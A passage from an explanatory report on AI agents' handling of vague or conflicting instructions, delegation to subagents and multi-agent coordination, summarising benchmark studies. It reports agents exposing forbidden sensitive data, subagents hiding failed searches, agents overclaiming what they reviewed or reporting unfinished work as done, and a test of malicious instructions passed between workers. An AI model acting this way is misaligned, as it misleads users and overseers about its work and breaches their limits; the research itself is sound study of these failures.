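Two of the three models were small versions, so stronger ones might make fewer mistakes. The agents could act without approval, so the results don't show how often accidents would happen in a company where someone has to confirm dangerous commands.

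### A well-supported answer to a different question

Mistakes in research do less immediate damage but may be harder to spot. A deep research agent searches the web and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by collecting two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who rephrased their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. The first query lacked a limit on scope in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

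Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave the edited questions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Another model scored the agents' reports on how well they answered the original questions. When all three kinds of information were missing, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. Missing scope and technical terms lowered scores more than missing preferences did.

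One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Omitting a detail doesn't always change the answer this much. When a question about an eczema treatment no longer said the eczema was moderate to severe, the agent covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

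The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. A reader who checked the sources for the report on tranexamic acid would find them no less reliable than before, even though much of the report was about the wrong patients. Checking citations therefore doesn't show whether a report answers the question the user had in mind.

With vaguer questions, a smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user's words, and a larger share came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read so far. Wen and colleagues think these terms probably came from the agents' training. The agents also retrieved more new documents, but their later searches didn't use more of what they had read. An agent can therefore read a lot without getting closer to what the user wanted.

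The agents usually gave no sign that they had noticed anything missing. The table shows what they did with the vaguest questions in each of the three tests.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went ahead | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

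### Instructions that pull in different directions

A task can also be overspecified, with instructions that conflict. *Silent Arbitration* found that language models doing an ordinary task usually don't point out such a conflict, so the user may assume that the work meets both instructions.

Some of Huang and colleagues' tasks contained a milder conflict. In the scheduling task with ambiguous constraints, agents were told not to retrieve anything clearly secret, but one tool was described as providing a packet used to complete the final submission. Agents could obey the prohibition and still finish the task, since they didn't need the packet. Huang and colleagues examined one combination of model and harness more closely on 33 tasks with both kinds of restricted tool. Sensitive data was exposed in none of the 99 runs with complete instructions, 56 of the 99 with ambiguous constraints, and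 98 of the 99 with no constraints. A general prohibition was therefore weak protection when a tool's description suggested that the forbidden material might be useful.

Developers can partly deal with incompatible instructions by ranking them according to who gave them, so that, for example, a company's rules override a customer's request. But ranking doesn't help when both instructions come from the same person, such as a manager who wants fourteen pages cut to under ten without losing anything. The agent then has to ask her which matters more, or at least tell her which one it dropped.

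### When one agent briefs another

A user may write a clear request and still get a poor result if the agent passes the work on. In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task among subagents and combines their results. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes one such system, explains that the link between orchestrator and subagent is basically a written prompt. The subagent interprets the prompt in its own context, so it has only the information the orchestrator gives it and what it can find itself.

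This makes the orchestrator responsible for writing a good brief. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends stating the exact question, the sources and tools the subagent may use, the form of the answer, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It warns against ever giving a subagent the instruction "fix everything".

A brief can also go wrong because the orchestrator adds something to it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on sets of simple factual questions, such as when five books came out or how fast four economies grew in a certain year. In some runs, a single agent searched the web for all the answers. In others, an orchestrator that couldn't search either had to delegate each question to a subagent or could choose whether to. Some of the facts were old enough to be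 in the models' training data, and others were too recent.

| Who did the work | Correct answers, older facts | Correct answers, recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that could delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did little harm when the orchestrator was likely to know the facts already, but it lowered accuracy by about ten points when the facts were new. The worst case was GPT-5 on recent economic growth, where accuracy fell from 89% with a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate.

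Orchestrators often added details to the questions, and many of these were wrong when the facts were recent. One question was about a book called *The Calamity Club*, but the orchestrator took it for a film and told the subagent to find the release year of the most notable film or short film with that exact title. A shorter question would have left the subagent free to discover the book. The longer one was more specific, but it sent the subagent looking for a film without indicating that "film" was a guess.

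Information was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator. One subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, a subagent gave 2016 as the publication year of a novel, and the orchestrator rejected this because it conflicted with its own answer of 2022. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only to a limited extent.

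The orchestrator and its subagents were copies of the same model, so they probably interpreted words in much the same way, but they lacked shared information. They were more like the outsiders who read other people's chat transcripts than like two strangers who mean different things by "blue". Delegation also had little chance to help on these tasks, since a single agent could manage all the questions in one list.

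Dividing the work may be more useful when there is a lot to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared two sets of 600 runs. Agents had to use subagents to review material in one set and work alone in the other. Those with subagents covered more of the material, but when they didn't finish it, their reports could still mislead readers about how much they had reviewed. A user who reads only the orchestrator's summary can't tell which parts no agent reviewed.

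### Ask, assume or carry on

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue silently. Suppose the manager's agent finds two versions of the chapter on costs and has an 80% chance of guessing which one belongs in the report. Answering a question takes the manager five minutes. Reading a stated assumption takes one minute, and if it's wrong, she needs another ten minutes to have the chapters swapped. If the agent says nothing and chooses wrongly, she discovers the mistake later and loses an hour.

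Suppose the agent also permanently deletes the version it doesn't use, and replacing the right chapter would take ten hours. The table gives the manager's expected loss in minutes.

| What the agent does | It keeps both versions | It deletes one |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on silently | 12 | 120 |
| Carries on and states its assumption | 3 | 121 |
| Asks first | 5 | 5 |

If the agent keeps both versions, stating its assumption is better than asking unless the chance of a wrong guess is above 40%. Saying nothing is best only if that chance is below 2%. But explaining a deletion to the manager doesn't restore the deleted chapter, so the agent should ask before deleting one unless it is more than 99% sure.

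A stated assumption also helps only if the manager notices it. If she overlooks half of the wrong assumptions, her expected loss when the agent keeps both versions rises from three minutes to eight, and asking becomes the better option. This is a danger with a deep research agent, which may state its assumption anywhere in a report of several thousand words.

Wen and colleagues found that reports with stated assumptions often lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Agents probably noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The scores also measured only the first report, while the main benefit of stating an assumption is that the user can correct it and get a better second report.

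All of this depends on the agent noticing that it has a choice to make, and the tests suggest that it often won't. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents were barely more careful when the danger was greater, so users can't count on them to be. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that the harness require confirmation for broad or irreversible actions, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones whatever the agent decides.

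Requiring approval for every action would probably make people pay less attention to each request. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see, according to company figures cited by Ji and colleagues. Most of those actions may well be fine, but someone who has just approved twenty harmless ones may not read the next request closely. The manager would do better to let the agent move chapters freely and ask for her approval only before deleting one.

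## Can AI agents coordinate through free-form messages?

The manager can answer her agent's question about deleting a chapter, but agents that share a job often have only each other to ask. They may be copies of one model working on different parts of a program, or agents from separate companies arranging a delivery. Developers can give their own agents a fixed format for messages, but they can't foresee every situation or make other companies' agents use the same format. The alternative is to let agents write to each other in whatever words they choose.

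Comparing two agents with one shows how well agents coordinate through free-form messages. Suppose a single agent scores 0.9 on a task when it has all the information, and two copies of it score 0.6 when each has half and they have to exchange messages. The coordination loss is 0.3. Without the single agent's score, we couldn't tell whether the pair coordinated poorly or the task was too hard for them.

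### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 32 models. The mazes were six-by-six grids with walls in about 30% of the cells. Each agent received a map of the same maze with about half of the cells hidden by question marks, but the two maps together showed every cell. The agents had to agree on each step before taking it, and the game ended if they walked into a wall. They had 50 turns and no instructions on how to describe a cell.

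A pair could get partial credit. If the shortest route had *a* steps and the last valid position the agents reached was *b* steps from the goal, they scored (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, a pair that started eight steps away and got stuck two steps from the goal scored 0.75.

When a single agent received the complete map, about half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third of the models did significantly worse when a single agent had to combine the two half-hidden maps. Nearly all of them did worse when a second copy of the model held the other map.

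| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but its pairs usually got only part of the way. GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone, and Davidson and colleagues attribute its few failures to the grading software misreading the route. Its performance was also nearly as good on 8×8 and 10×10 grids. Free-form messages are therefore good enough for this task if the agents use them well.

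The experimenters may have lowered some scores through their instructions. They told the agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which could discourage checking. They also didn't clearly say that the agents had to stay together. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored separately, which the grading software couldn't handle. Some of that model's drop in score may therefore come from an underspecified task rather than poor coordination.

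### Row first or column first?

In one of the failed games, two copies of Grok 3 wrote coordinates differently. The first put the row before the column, without saying so, and the second put the column first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same cells either way, so the agents could agree on both without noticing the difference. The two cells next to the start caused more trouble, because the cell one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other.

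| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | open | hidden |
| Row 2, column 1 | hidden | wall |

The first agent told its partner that (1,2) and (2,1) were both open, although it couldn't see (2,1). An agent that puts the column first would read (1,2) as column 1, row 2, where the second agent's map has a wall. The agents could argue about (1,2) indefinitely, because each has a map that seems to prove it right.

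The other cell is more dangerous. The second agent reads (2,1) as column 2, row 1, which is hidden on its map, so it has no reason to object. If the two agree to move to (2,1), the second agent expects to go right along an open path, while the first expects to go down, where there is a wall. Neither can tell from their agreement that they mean different cells.

An agent can count from zero or one, start from any of the four corners, and put either the row or the column first, so there are 16 ways to write the same cell as two numbers. Mismatches can be common even if agents have the same habits. If each agent independently puts the row first nine times out of ten, a pair will disagree about the order in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of games. Either agent could prevent this by writing "row first, counting from 1 at the top left" in its first message. It could also say that the cell to the right of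 the start is (1,2), which would reveal a mismatch that giving the coordinates of the start and goal would not.

### What a good first message does

In the example Davidson and colleagues give, o3 used its opening message to set out a complete scheme for describing the maze, fix the starting position, ask for the missing cells and propose what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini's opening message explained the symbols on its map but didn't propose a scheme or clearly state where the agents were.

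Which model spoke first also mattered. When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they averaged 0.77 if o3 began and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In a sample game that GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's style. It still proposed a coordinate system, but it worked step by step instead of working out the whole map first.

This suggested a cheap remedy, which Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. A strong, expensive model starts the conversation, and a weaker, cheaper one takes over. They tested this by letting o3 and a weak model exchange between two and eight turns before a second copy of the weak model replaced o3. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results for both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message couldn't have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map. They also tried the reverse, bringing in o3 after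 two weak models had started. The longer the weak models had talked, the less o3 could improve the outcome.

The transcripts fit this result. Davidson and colleagues rated whether the agents in 53 pairings of models had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings that did more of this scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Games averaged 0.75 when agents planned more than three moves ahead and 0.47 when they planned only locally. But planning ahead didn't help agents that hadn't agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps or merged them, presumably because they were planning a route through cells they couldn't see.

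Stronger models do more of all these things, so the correlation alone doesn't show that good groundwork causes success. The analysis adjusts for the models' strength, but a moderate unmeasured difference between pairs could still weaken the result. Relay inference is better evidence, because the same weak models finish the game and only the opening changes.

### Two features, one program

Agents in a maze can check a claim against their own maps, at least for the cells they can see, but agents writing software together may have no way to see each other's work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this situation with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add one feature to the same program, working on separate copies. Neither could see its partner's assignment or changes, but they could message each other at any time. Software then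 merged their work and ran tests for both features.

The features were small, averaging 52 changed lines, and people had written a joint solution to confirm that all of them could work together. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflicted. The table compares pairs of agents with a single agent that had to build both features. The single agent's percentages were calculated from the reported counts.

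| Model | One agent | Two agents, no messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the success rate for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 25%, about half that of a single agent, though the detailed figures are slightly better. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages seem not to have helped, since none of the models did significantly better with them than without.

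This is partly because of how the evaluation software merged the agents' work. When two programmers change the same lines, ordinary merging software reports a conflict and leaves someone to resolve it. The evaluation software tried an ordinary merge first. If the resulting program didn't pass the tests, it tried keeping both versions of the disputed lines, and if that failed too, it had a small language model try to resolve the conflict.

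With ordinary merging alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 16.7% and 12.3%. The advantage disappeared after the extra merging steps, which repaired many of the conflicts created by pairs without messages. This suggests that messages helped these two models mostly with merge conflicts, many of which software could repair anyway.

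Pairs that planned early also had fewer merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference held at seven of the eight levels of difficulty. Conflict-free pairs also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 on average, compared with 22.5) and made about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs with conflicts. Agents that are already in trouble have more to ask about, so these ratios don't show that agents should ask fewer questions.

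In a small test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% chance that two both work implies about an 83% chance for each, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, which suggests that larger groups also coordinated less well.

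### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

Agents only have to agree on who edits which lines to avoid a merge conflict, but to produce a working program they also have to agree on what those lines should do. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the lines should do.

Their program had a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called "case_sensitive", which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. It was supposed to be off by default, as in the program's existing sorting function. The other agent had to add an option to list the groups in reverse. Both options had to go into the short block of code that lists the function's inputs, and merging software treats separate changes to one block as a conflict.

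The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about files, line numbers and who would edit what. The second agent added both options to its own copy to prevent a conflict, but reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default. The first agent had the correct default in its copy and had mentioned that the default should match the sorting function, but it didn't notice the discrepancy. The pair failed the task.

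The second agent's report was clear, but "on" was wrong. More precise wording wouldn't have corrected the error, but an example might have. If either agent had written that "CA" and "ca" should normally end up in one group, the other could have compared this with its own version.

The instructions probably encouraged the agents to concentrate on line numbers. The agents had to prevent any merge conflicts, specify exact file paths and lines, and divide files into sections that didn't overlap. Khatua and colleagues added these requirements after earlier agents sent vague messages and edited the same code. But they never asked the agents to agree on default values or compare examples of what the program should do. The agents were good at the coordination they were asked for, so the experiment may underestimate what they could do with broader instructions.

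### When the partner ignores a clear message

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed conversations and gave each a main cause. They attributed 21 failures to an agent disregarding what its partner had clearly said it was doing, 16 to broken promises, and 13 to failures of communication.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the partner's stated plan | 42% | One agent says where it will insert new code, and the other works as though that code won't exist |
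| Not keeping a commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it as done, but it is missing from the merged program |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

Even the third group isn't mainly about loose wording, since a question can be clear and still go unanswered. In the best example of ambiguity, one agent renamed a function from "edit_file" to "edit_files" so that it could handle several files. Its partner kept writing code for a single file, and the merged program failed when it received a list.

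Some of the 42% could be failures of language, because an agent that seems to ignore its partner's message may have misunderstood it, and a transcript doesn't always show which happened. The sample is also weak evidence of how much of the overall failure rate comes from coordination, since a single GPT-5 agent failed more than half of the tasks too.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may make agents reluctant to rely on each other's reports. Developers train models to look for evidence and resist unsupported claims, since a user might be trying to mislead them. An agent that is told "I added the handler at line 50" will look for the handler but won't find it, because each agent works in its own copy of the program. This could explain why agents disregard clear messages, though *CooperBench* doesn't test it. An agent could make its report easier to believe by pasting the new code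 into the message. Its partner still couldn't inspect the other copy, but would know exactly what the code was supposed to look like.

### Thirty-two puzzles

GPT-5 and a copy of itself solved 97% of the mazes but only 28% of the programming tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far coordination depends on the task by giving 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, 50 times each. As in the maze experiment, each agent had part of the information and the pair could write freely to each other.

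In a control condition, one agent received both partial views and had to combine them without a partner. The table shows average scores across all the models, where 1 is a perfect answer.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and routes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Networks and relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
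| Schedules and other constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On map puzzles, the total coordination loss was 0.322 (0.748 − 0.426). Only 0.049 of this appeared when one agent had to combine the two views, and 0.273 appeared when the views were split between different agents. In all three families, at least 80% of the loss came from this split. The models could usually combine information they had, but they often failed to communicate it or to use what they received.

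Map puzzles were probably hardest because one wrong step ruins the rest of a route, whereas a wrong answer about one family relationship doesn't affect the other answers. The scoring may also help explain the contrast with *CooperBench*, which gave no credit for a nearly correct program.

The loss was smaller for stronger models. The weakest lost roughly half the score they got alone. GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.95 and 0.87. On schedules and constraints, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one agent with all the information, as did two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sun and colleagues don't establish why, but a partner may sometimes catch a mistake that an agent working alone would miss.

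A strong partner also helped a weak one. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35 with a copy of itself and 0.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to Sonnet's 0.87 than to its own score. It made no difference which of the two spoke first. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 did slightly better when the weaker model began, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.71. Letting the stronger model begin may therefore help only on certain tasks or with certain pairs, but three pairings are too few to settle this.

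### Where the conversations broke down

Sun and colleagues used descriptions of 700 failures to identify four things that failing pairs often neglected: basing their claims on information that one partner had, asking for missing information, combining the two views before deciding, and checking the answer before accepting it.

In a game with a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls that weren't there because it had swapped the rows and columns of the walls on its own map. For example, it reported a wall at (3,1) as (1,3). Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned their route around them. The copies of Grok 3 had a similar mix-up because they used different conventions, whereas here one agent misreported its own map. Agreeing on a convention would have helped the Grok pair but might not have helped this one.

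Two copies of GPT-4o mini failed in a different way on a logic puzzle about people, houses and drinks. Each had six clues. They took turns announcing one clue per message and drew conclusions from those they had heard so far. Neither asked for a specific fact. After seven messages, they declared the puzzle finished with only one of 12 details correct.

DeepSeek V4 Pro showed both of the other failures. In one maze, its copies agreed on a single step to the right, and one of them then announced that they had reached the goal. In another, an agent wrote a combined map with a wall at (3,4). In the same message, it proposed a route through that cell, described the cell as open, and ended the game before its partner could object.

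These failures usually occurred together. In 67% of the failed games, the pair had neglected at least two of the four things, but in 13% they had done all four. Human experts who labelled a sample of games agreed only moderately about whether claims had a proper basis, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Four additions to the instructions

If agents fail because they skip these steps, telling them not to should help. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the instructions:

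- Say where each factual claim comes from, and keep anything assumed out of the final answer.
- Ask the partner for one specific piece of information in the second message.
- Before proposing an answer, write out the facts from both views and what follows from them.
- Before either agent ends the game, the other must redo the work and show it.

Together, the rules recovered 38.3% of the coordination loss, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. They recovered 27% on map puzzles, 41% on networks and relationships, and 53% on schedules and constraints. The agents averaged 15.9 turns instead of 18.2, but wrote 43% more text.

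To see which rules mattered, Sun and colleagues also left them out one at a time.

| Rules in the instructions | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% |
| Without writing out the combined facts | 36.3% |
| Without giving sources | 27.7% |
| Without asking a question | 18.4% |
| Without redoing the work | 9.9% |

Requiring agents to redo the work seems to have helped most, while requiring them to write out combined facts added little once the other rules were in place. The margins of error overlap, though, and the most useful rule varied by puzzle. Checking mattered most for route puzzles, giving sources for relationship puzzles, and asking questions for scheduling puzzles.

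The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The rules raised the average score by 0.079 in the main results, but by only 0.037 (from 0.402 to 0.439) in a comparison of conversation lengths on 31 of the tasks. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average for all 11 models, which suggests that this comparison used weaker models. A pair of GPT-5 agents already scores 0.93, so it has much less room to improve.

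In *CooperBench*, improving the instructions helped only marginally, perhaps because the agents couldn't follow the most valuable of the four rules. Although an agent can retrace a route from the facts in the conversation, it can't test a merged program when it has only its own half.

### Is the language at fault?

Some agents coordinate very well in natural language, which is the best argument against blaming the language when others fail. GPT-5 had the same mazes, language and lack of format instructions as GPT-4.1 mini. The relay experiment is more direct evidence, because one good message in ordinary language improved the play of weak models that had been failing in that same language.

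Interpreting words in the same way was not enough for agents to coordinate, either. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 presumably understood each other about as well as any two agents could, yet they scored only 0.48 in the mazes and sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a game with Claude Sonnet 4, the two averaged 0.86, better than either model did with a copy of itself.

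Natural language is still part of the problem. One Grok 3 agent wrote (1,2) without specifying which number was the row, an ambiguity that a notation with labelled rows and columns would have prevented. A strong model like o3 avoids this by explaining its notation, but a weaker one may not recognise that it needs to. Natural language can therefore be enough for one pair of agents but not for another.

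A better notation would have helped the programmers much less. It might have prevented the confusion over "edit_file", but it wouldn't have made an agent keep a promise or take account of a plan it had already received. It also wouldn't have stopped the second agent from reporting the wrong default for "case_sensitive".

### Pairs that worked

Some pairs of agents in *CooperBench* coordinated successfully through ordinary messages. Some of these pairs divided the work into roles, and both agents confirmed the division, so each knew the other had seen the proposal. Some assigned each other exact ranges of lines, as their instructions had told them to. In others, one agent proposed several complete plans for who would do what, and its partner only had to pick one. Khatua and colleagues found that such behaviour was rare overall and largely absent from the failures.

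Agents could also clear up a misunderstanding. In one maze, Grok 3 mini proposed a legal move and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected. Grok 3 mini recognised that they were confused about the map, went back over the relevant cells and asked whether its partner agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted its mistake, and they carried on. If Grok 3 mini had simply given way, the pair would have lost the correct move.

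The models in the maze and programming experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a limit on what agents can do now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated through messages in an incident that July.

A pair of agents that fails more often than a single agent can still be worth using if speed matters. Suppose one GPT-5 agent takes an hour to build two features and a pair takes half an hour. If every fresh attempt had the same chance of success as in *CooperBench*, one agent would need about 2.1 attempts on average and finish in 125 minutes. A pair would need about 3.6 attempts and finish in 107 minutes, which is 18 minutes sooner, but its two agents would use 214 minutes of computing time, or 71% more. In practice, some tasks would fail on every attempt, and someone would also have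 to run tests that reliably detected failures.

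## Would a more precise medium than natural language do better?

Labelled coordinates would have prevented the two copies of Grok 3 from getting confused in the maze. Engineers tried to give software agents a more exact medium long before language models existed. Some designed formal languages and message formats. Others now have agents make commitments that a program can check. Newer research sends a model's internal numbers instead of words.

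### Words with official definitions

In the 1990s, researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed it with an Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). In both, every message has a *performative*, which labels it as, for example, a statement ("tell" in KQML) or a question ("ask-if"). To check whether a hardware store has bow saws, a builder's agent sends the store's agent an "ask-if" message with the content "in_stock(bow_saw)" and the name of the ontology, or formal vocabulary, that the content comes from. If the store has one, its agent replies with a "tell" message with the same content.

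The official definitions of these performatives refer to the agents' beliefs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains that an agent sending "tell" in KQML tells the receiver that it believes the content, and that further conditions describe both agents' mental states before and after the message. FIPA-ACL also requires senders to believe what they assert.

The builder can't check this. The store's agent may be a little code around an old stock database, and it isn't clear what it would take for such a program to believe it has a saw. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both raised the problem of checking compliance in 1998. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) reports that Wooldridge also thought verifying a program against the definitions would take too much computation,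 and that some platforms for programming agents ignored the definitions altogether.

Message content was a separate problem. KQML does not restrict the format of the information it carries, as *Modification of Contract Net Protocol(CNP)* (2013) notes. FIPA-ACL lets the sender name an ontology, but Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, point out that the name is only a label. If the store's ontology counts spare blades as saws and the builder's doesn't, naming the ontology won't resolve the difference.

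Singh proposed giving messages a public meaning instead. On his account, which *G2CP* (2026) summarises, a message creates a social commitment that others can observe. If the store's agent promises to hold a saw until six, the builder can check whether the saw is there before six without knowing what the agent believes.

### What a protocol fixes

Today's protocols mostly don't cover beliefs. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) specifies how agents format messages, report errors and advertise what they can do. Fleming and colleagues give a request to book a flight as an example of such a message.

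| Part of the message | Content |
|---|---|
| Kind of message | request |
| Sender | agent-travel-7 |
| Receiver | agent-booking-4 |
| Task | book_flight |
| Prompt | I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday. |

The protocol fixes the form of the message but leaves the receiving agent to interpret the last line. Even if the agent parses every field correctly, it may not be able to tell which of New York's airports the sender wants, or which Tuesday, so it has to guess, ask or refuse. The manager's "Tidy up the report before Friday" would be just as vague in the same field as it was in her note.

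The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from Ecma International, makes ordinary language the main content of its messages, each of which has a field declaring its format. An agent could send the same sentence about New York as plain text and receive a structured list of flights in the same kind of message. Agents also describe their abilities in readable text, whereas A2A uses machine-readable "Agent Cards".

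*The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of NLIP and A2A. On one machine, a simple hand-over between agents took 8 milliseconds with NLIP and 66 with the standard A2A software. Most of the difference came from setting up the connection, and it shrank or disappeared when the A2A software reused connections. When the task also involved a language model, the whole process took 778 milliseconds with NLIP and 859 with A2A. The experiment measured only delay, so it doesn't show which protocol leads to fewer misunderstandings.

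### Agreeing on the blanks first

Fleming and colleagues propose adding a layer that deals with meaning. Before working together, two agents compare lists of the schemas they support and choose one. A schema defines the tasks in some area and the information each requires. A travel schema might require an origin code, a destination code and a date to book a flight. Given a request for a flight from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday, the software can fill in "LAX" and the date, but it finds several codes for New York and sends back a query about that field alone.

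The tests used ambiguous general-knowledge questions and flight bookings. One version of the agent had to guess, another could ask a question in its own words, and the third went through the fields of a schema. The table gives Claude Sonnet's accuracy.

| Request | Guessing | Free to ask | Using a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear question | 69% | 73% | 69% |
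| Ambiguous booking | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Clear booking | 23% | 33% | 66% |

Some of the improvement came from having a fixed routine for asking, so Fleming and colleagues also ran the routine without showing the agent the possible values for each field. With ambiguous bookings, accuracy stayed at 72%, since an agent can notice that a customer hasn't named an airline without seeing a list of airlines. With ambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, barely above guessing, though on a smaller sample. The list of possible readings therefore mattered most for the questions, where it would be hardest to write in advance. The agent also received a correct answer every time it asked for clarification, which a real customer might not give.

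### Promises that a program can check

Some of the programming agents in *CooperBench* ignored a partner's plan or reported work they hadn't done. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by making the harness do the checking. Their agents can publish contracts and findings about the code, but can't message each other. The contracts describe what each part of the program will offer the others. The harness shows the findings to other agents when they open the relevant file.

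For example, one agent's contract might specify that its document parser will have an attribute called "errors". Other agents can start writing code that relies on that attribute. If the finished parser stores its errors under "_problems" instead, the harness rejects it and reports that "errors" is missing. The agent then has to change the code or revise the contract. If it revises the contract, any agent that registered as depending on the attribute can't finish until it has read the new version.

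Xue and colleagues compared this with other arrangements on three sets of tasks, in which agents had to build a whole program from a written description. They tested five models, and the teams had three workers. The scores are the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. The two middle scores are calculated from the percentage gains they reported.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
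| One agent | 0.47 |
| Team with free-form messages | 0.41 |
| Separate workers, with a manager merging their code | 0.48 |
| Team with contracts and shared findings | 0.52 |

The last team scored 28% higher than the team with free-form messages and finished 16.5% sooner. It scored 10.6% higher than a single agent but used 46% more tokens. In one model's results by difficulty, a single agent did best on the easiest tasks.

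This is good evidence that checkable commitments can raise joint success, but it doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because Xue and colleagues removed the messages, changed how agents shared findings and added automatic checks all at once. They didn't test a team that kept its messages and attached contracts to them, which is what most developers would probably try first. The checks did find real problems. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness rejected 16% of submissions and found at least one broken contract in 54% of tasks.

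Such a checker would catch only some of the failures in *CooperBench*. It would flag an agent that had promised a function called "edit_file" and delivered "edit_files". But it compares the names and order of a function's inputs, not their default values, so it would have accepted the wrong default for "case_sensitive". A test that groups "CA" with "ca" would have caught that mistake if someone had written the right answer into the test.

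Removing free-form messages also removed a way for agents to mislead each other. Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. The instructions reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases with free-form messages and in none with contracts, because contracts gave the compromised worker no way to send a message. The experiment didn't test whether the worker could have hidden the same instructions in a contract or in the code.

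### How much do examples help?

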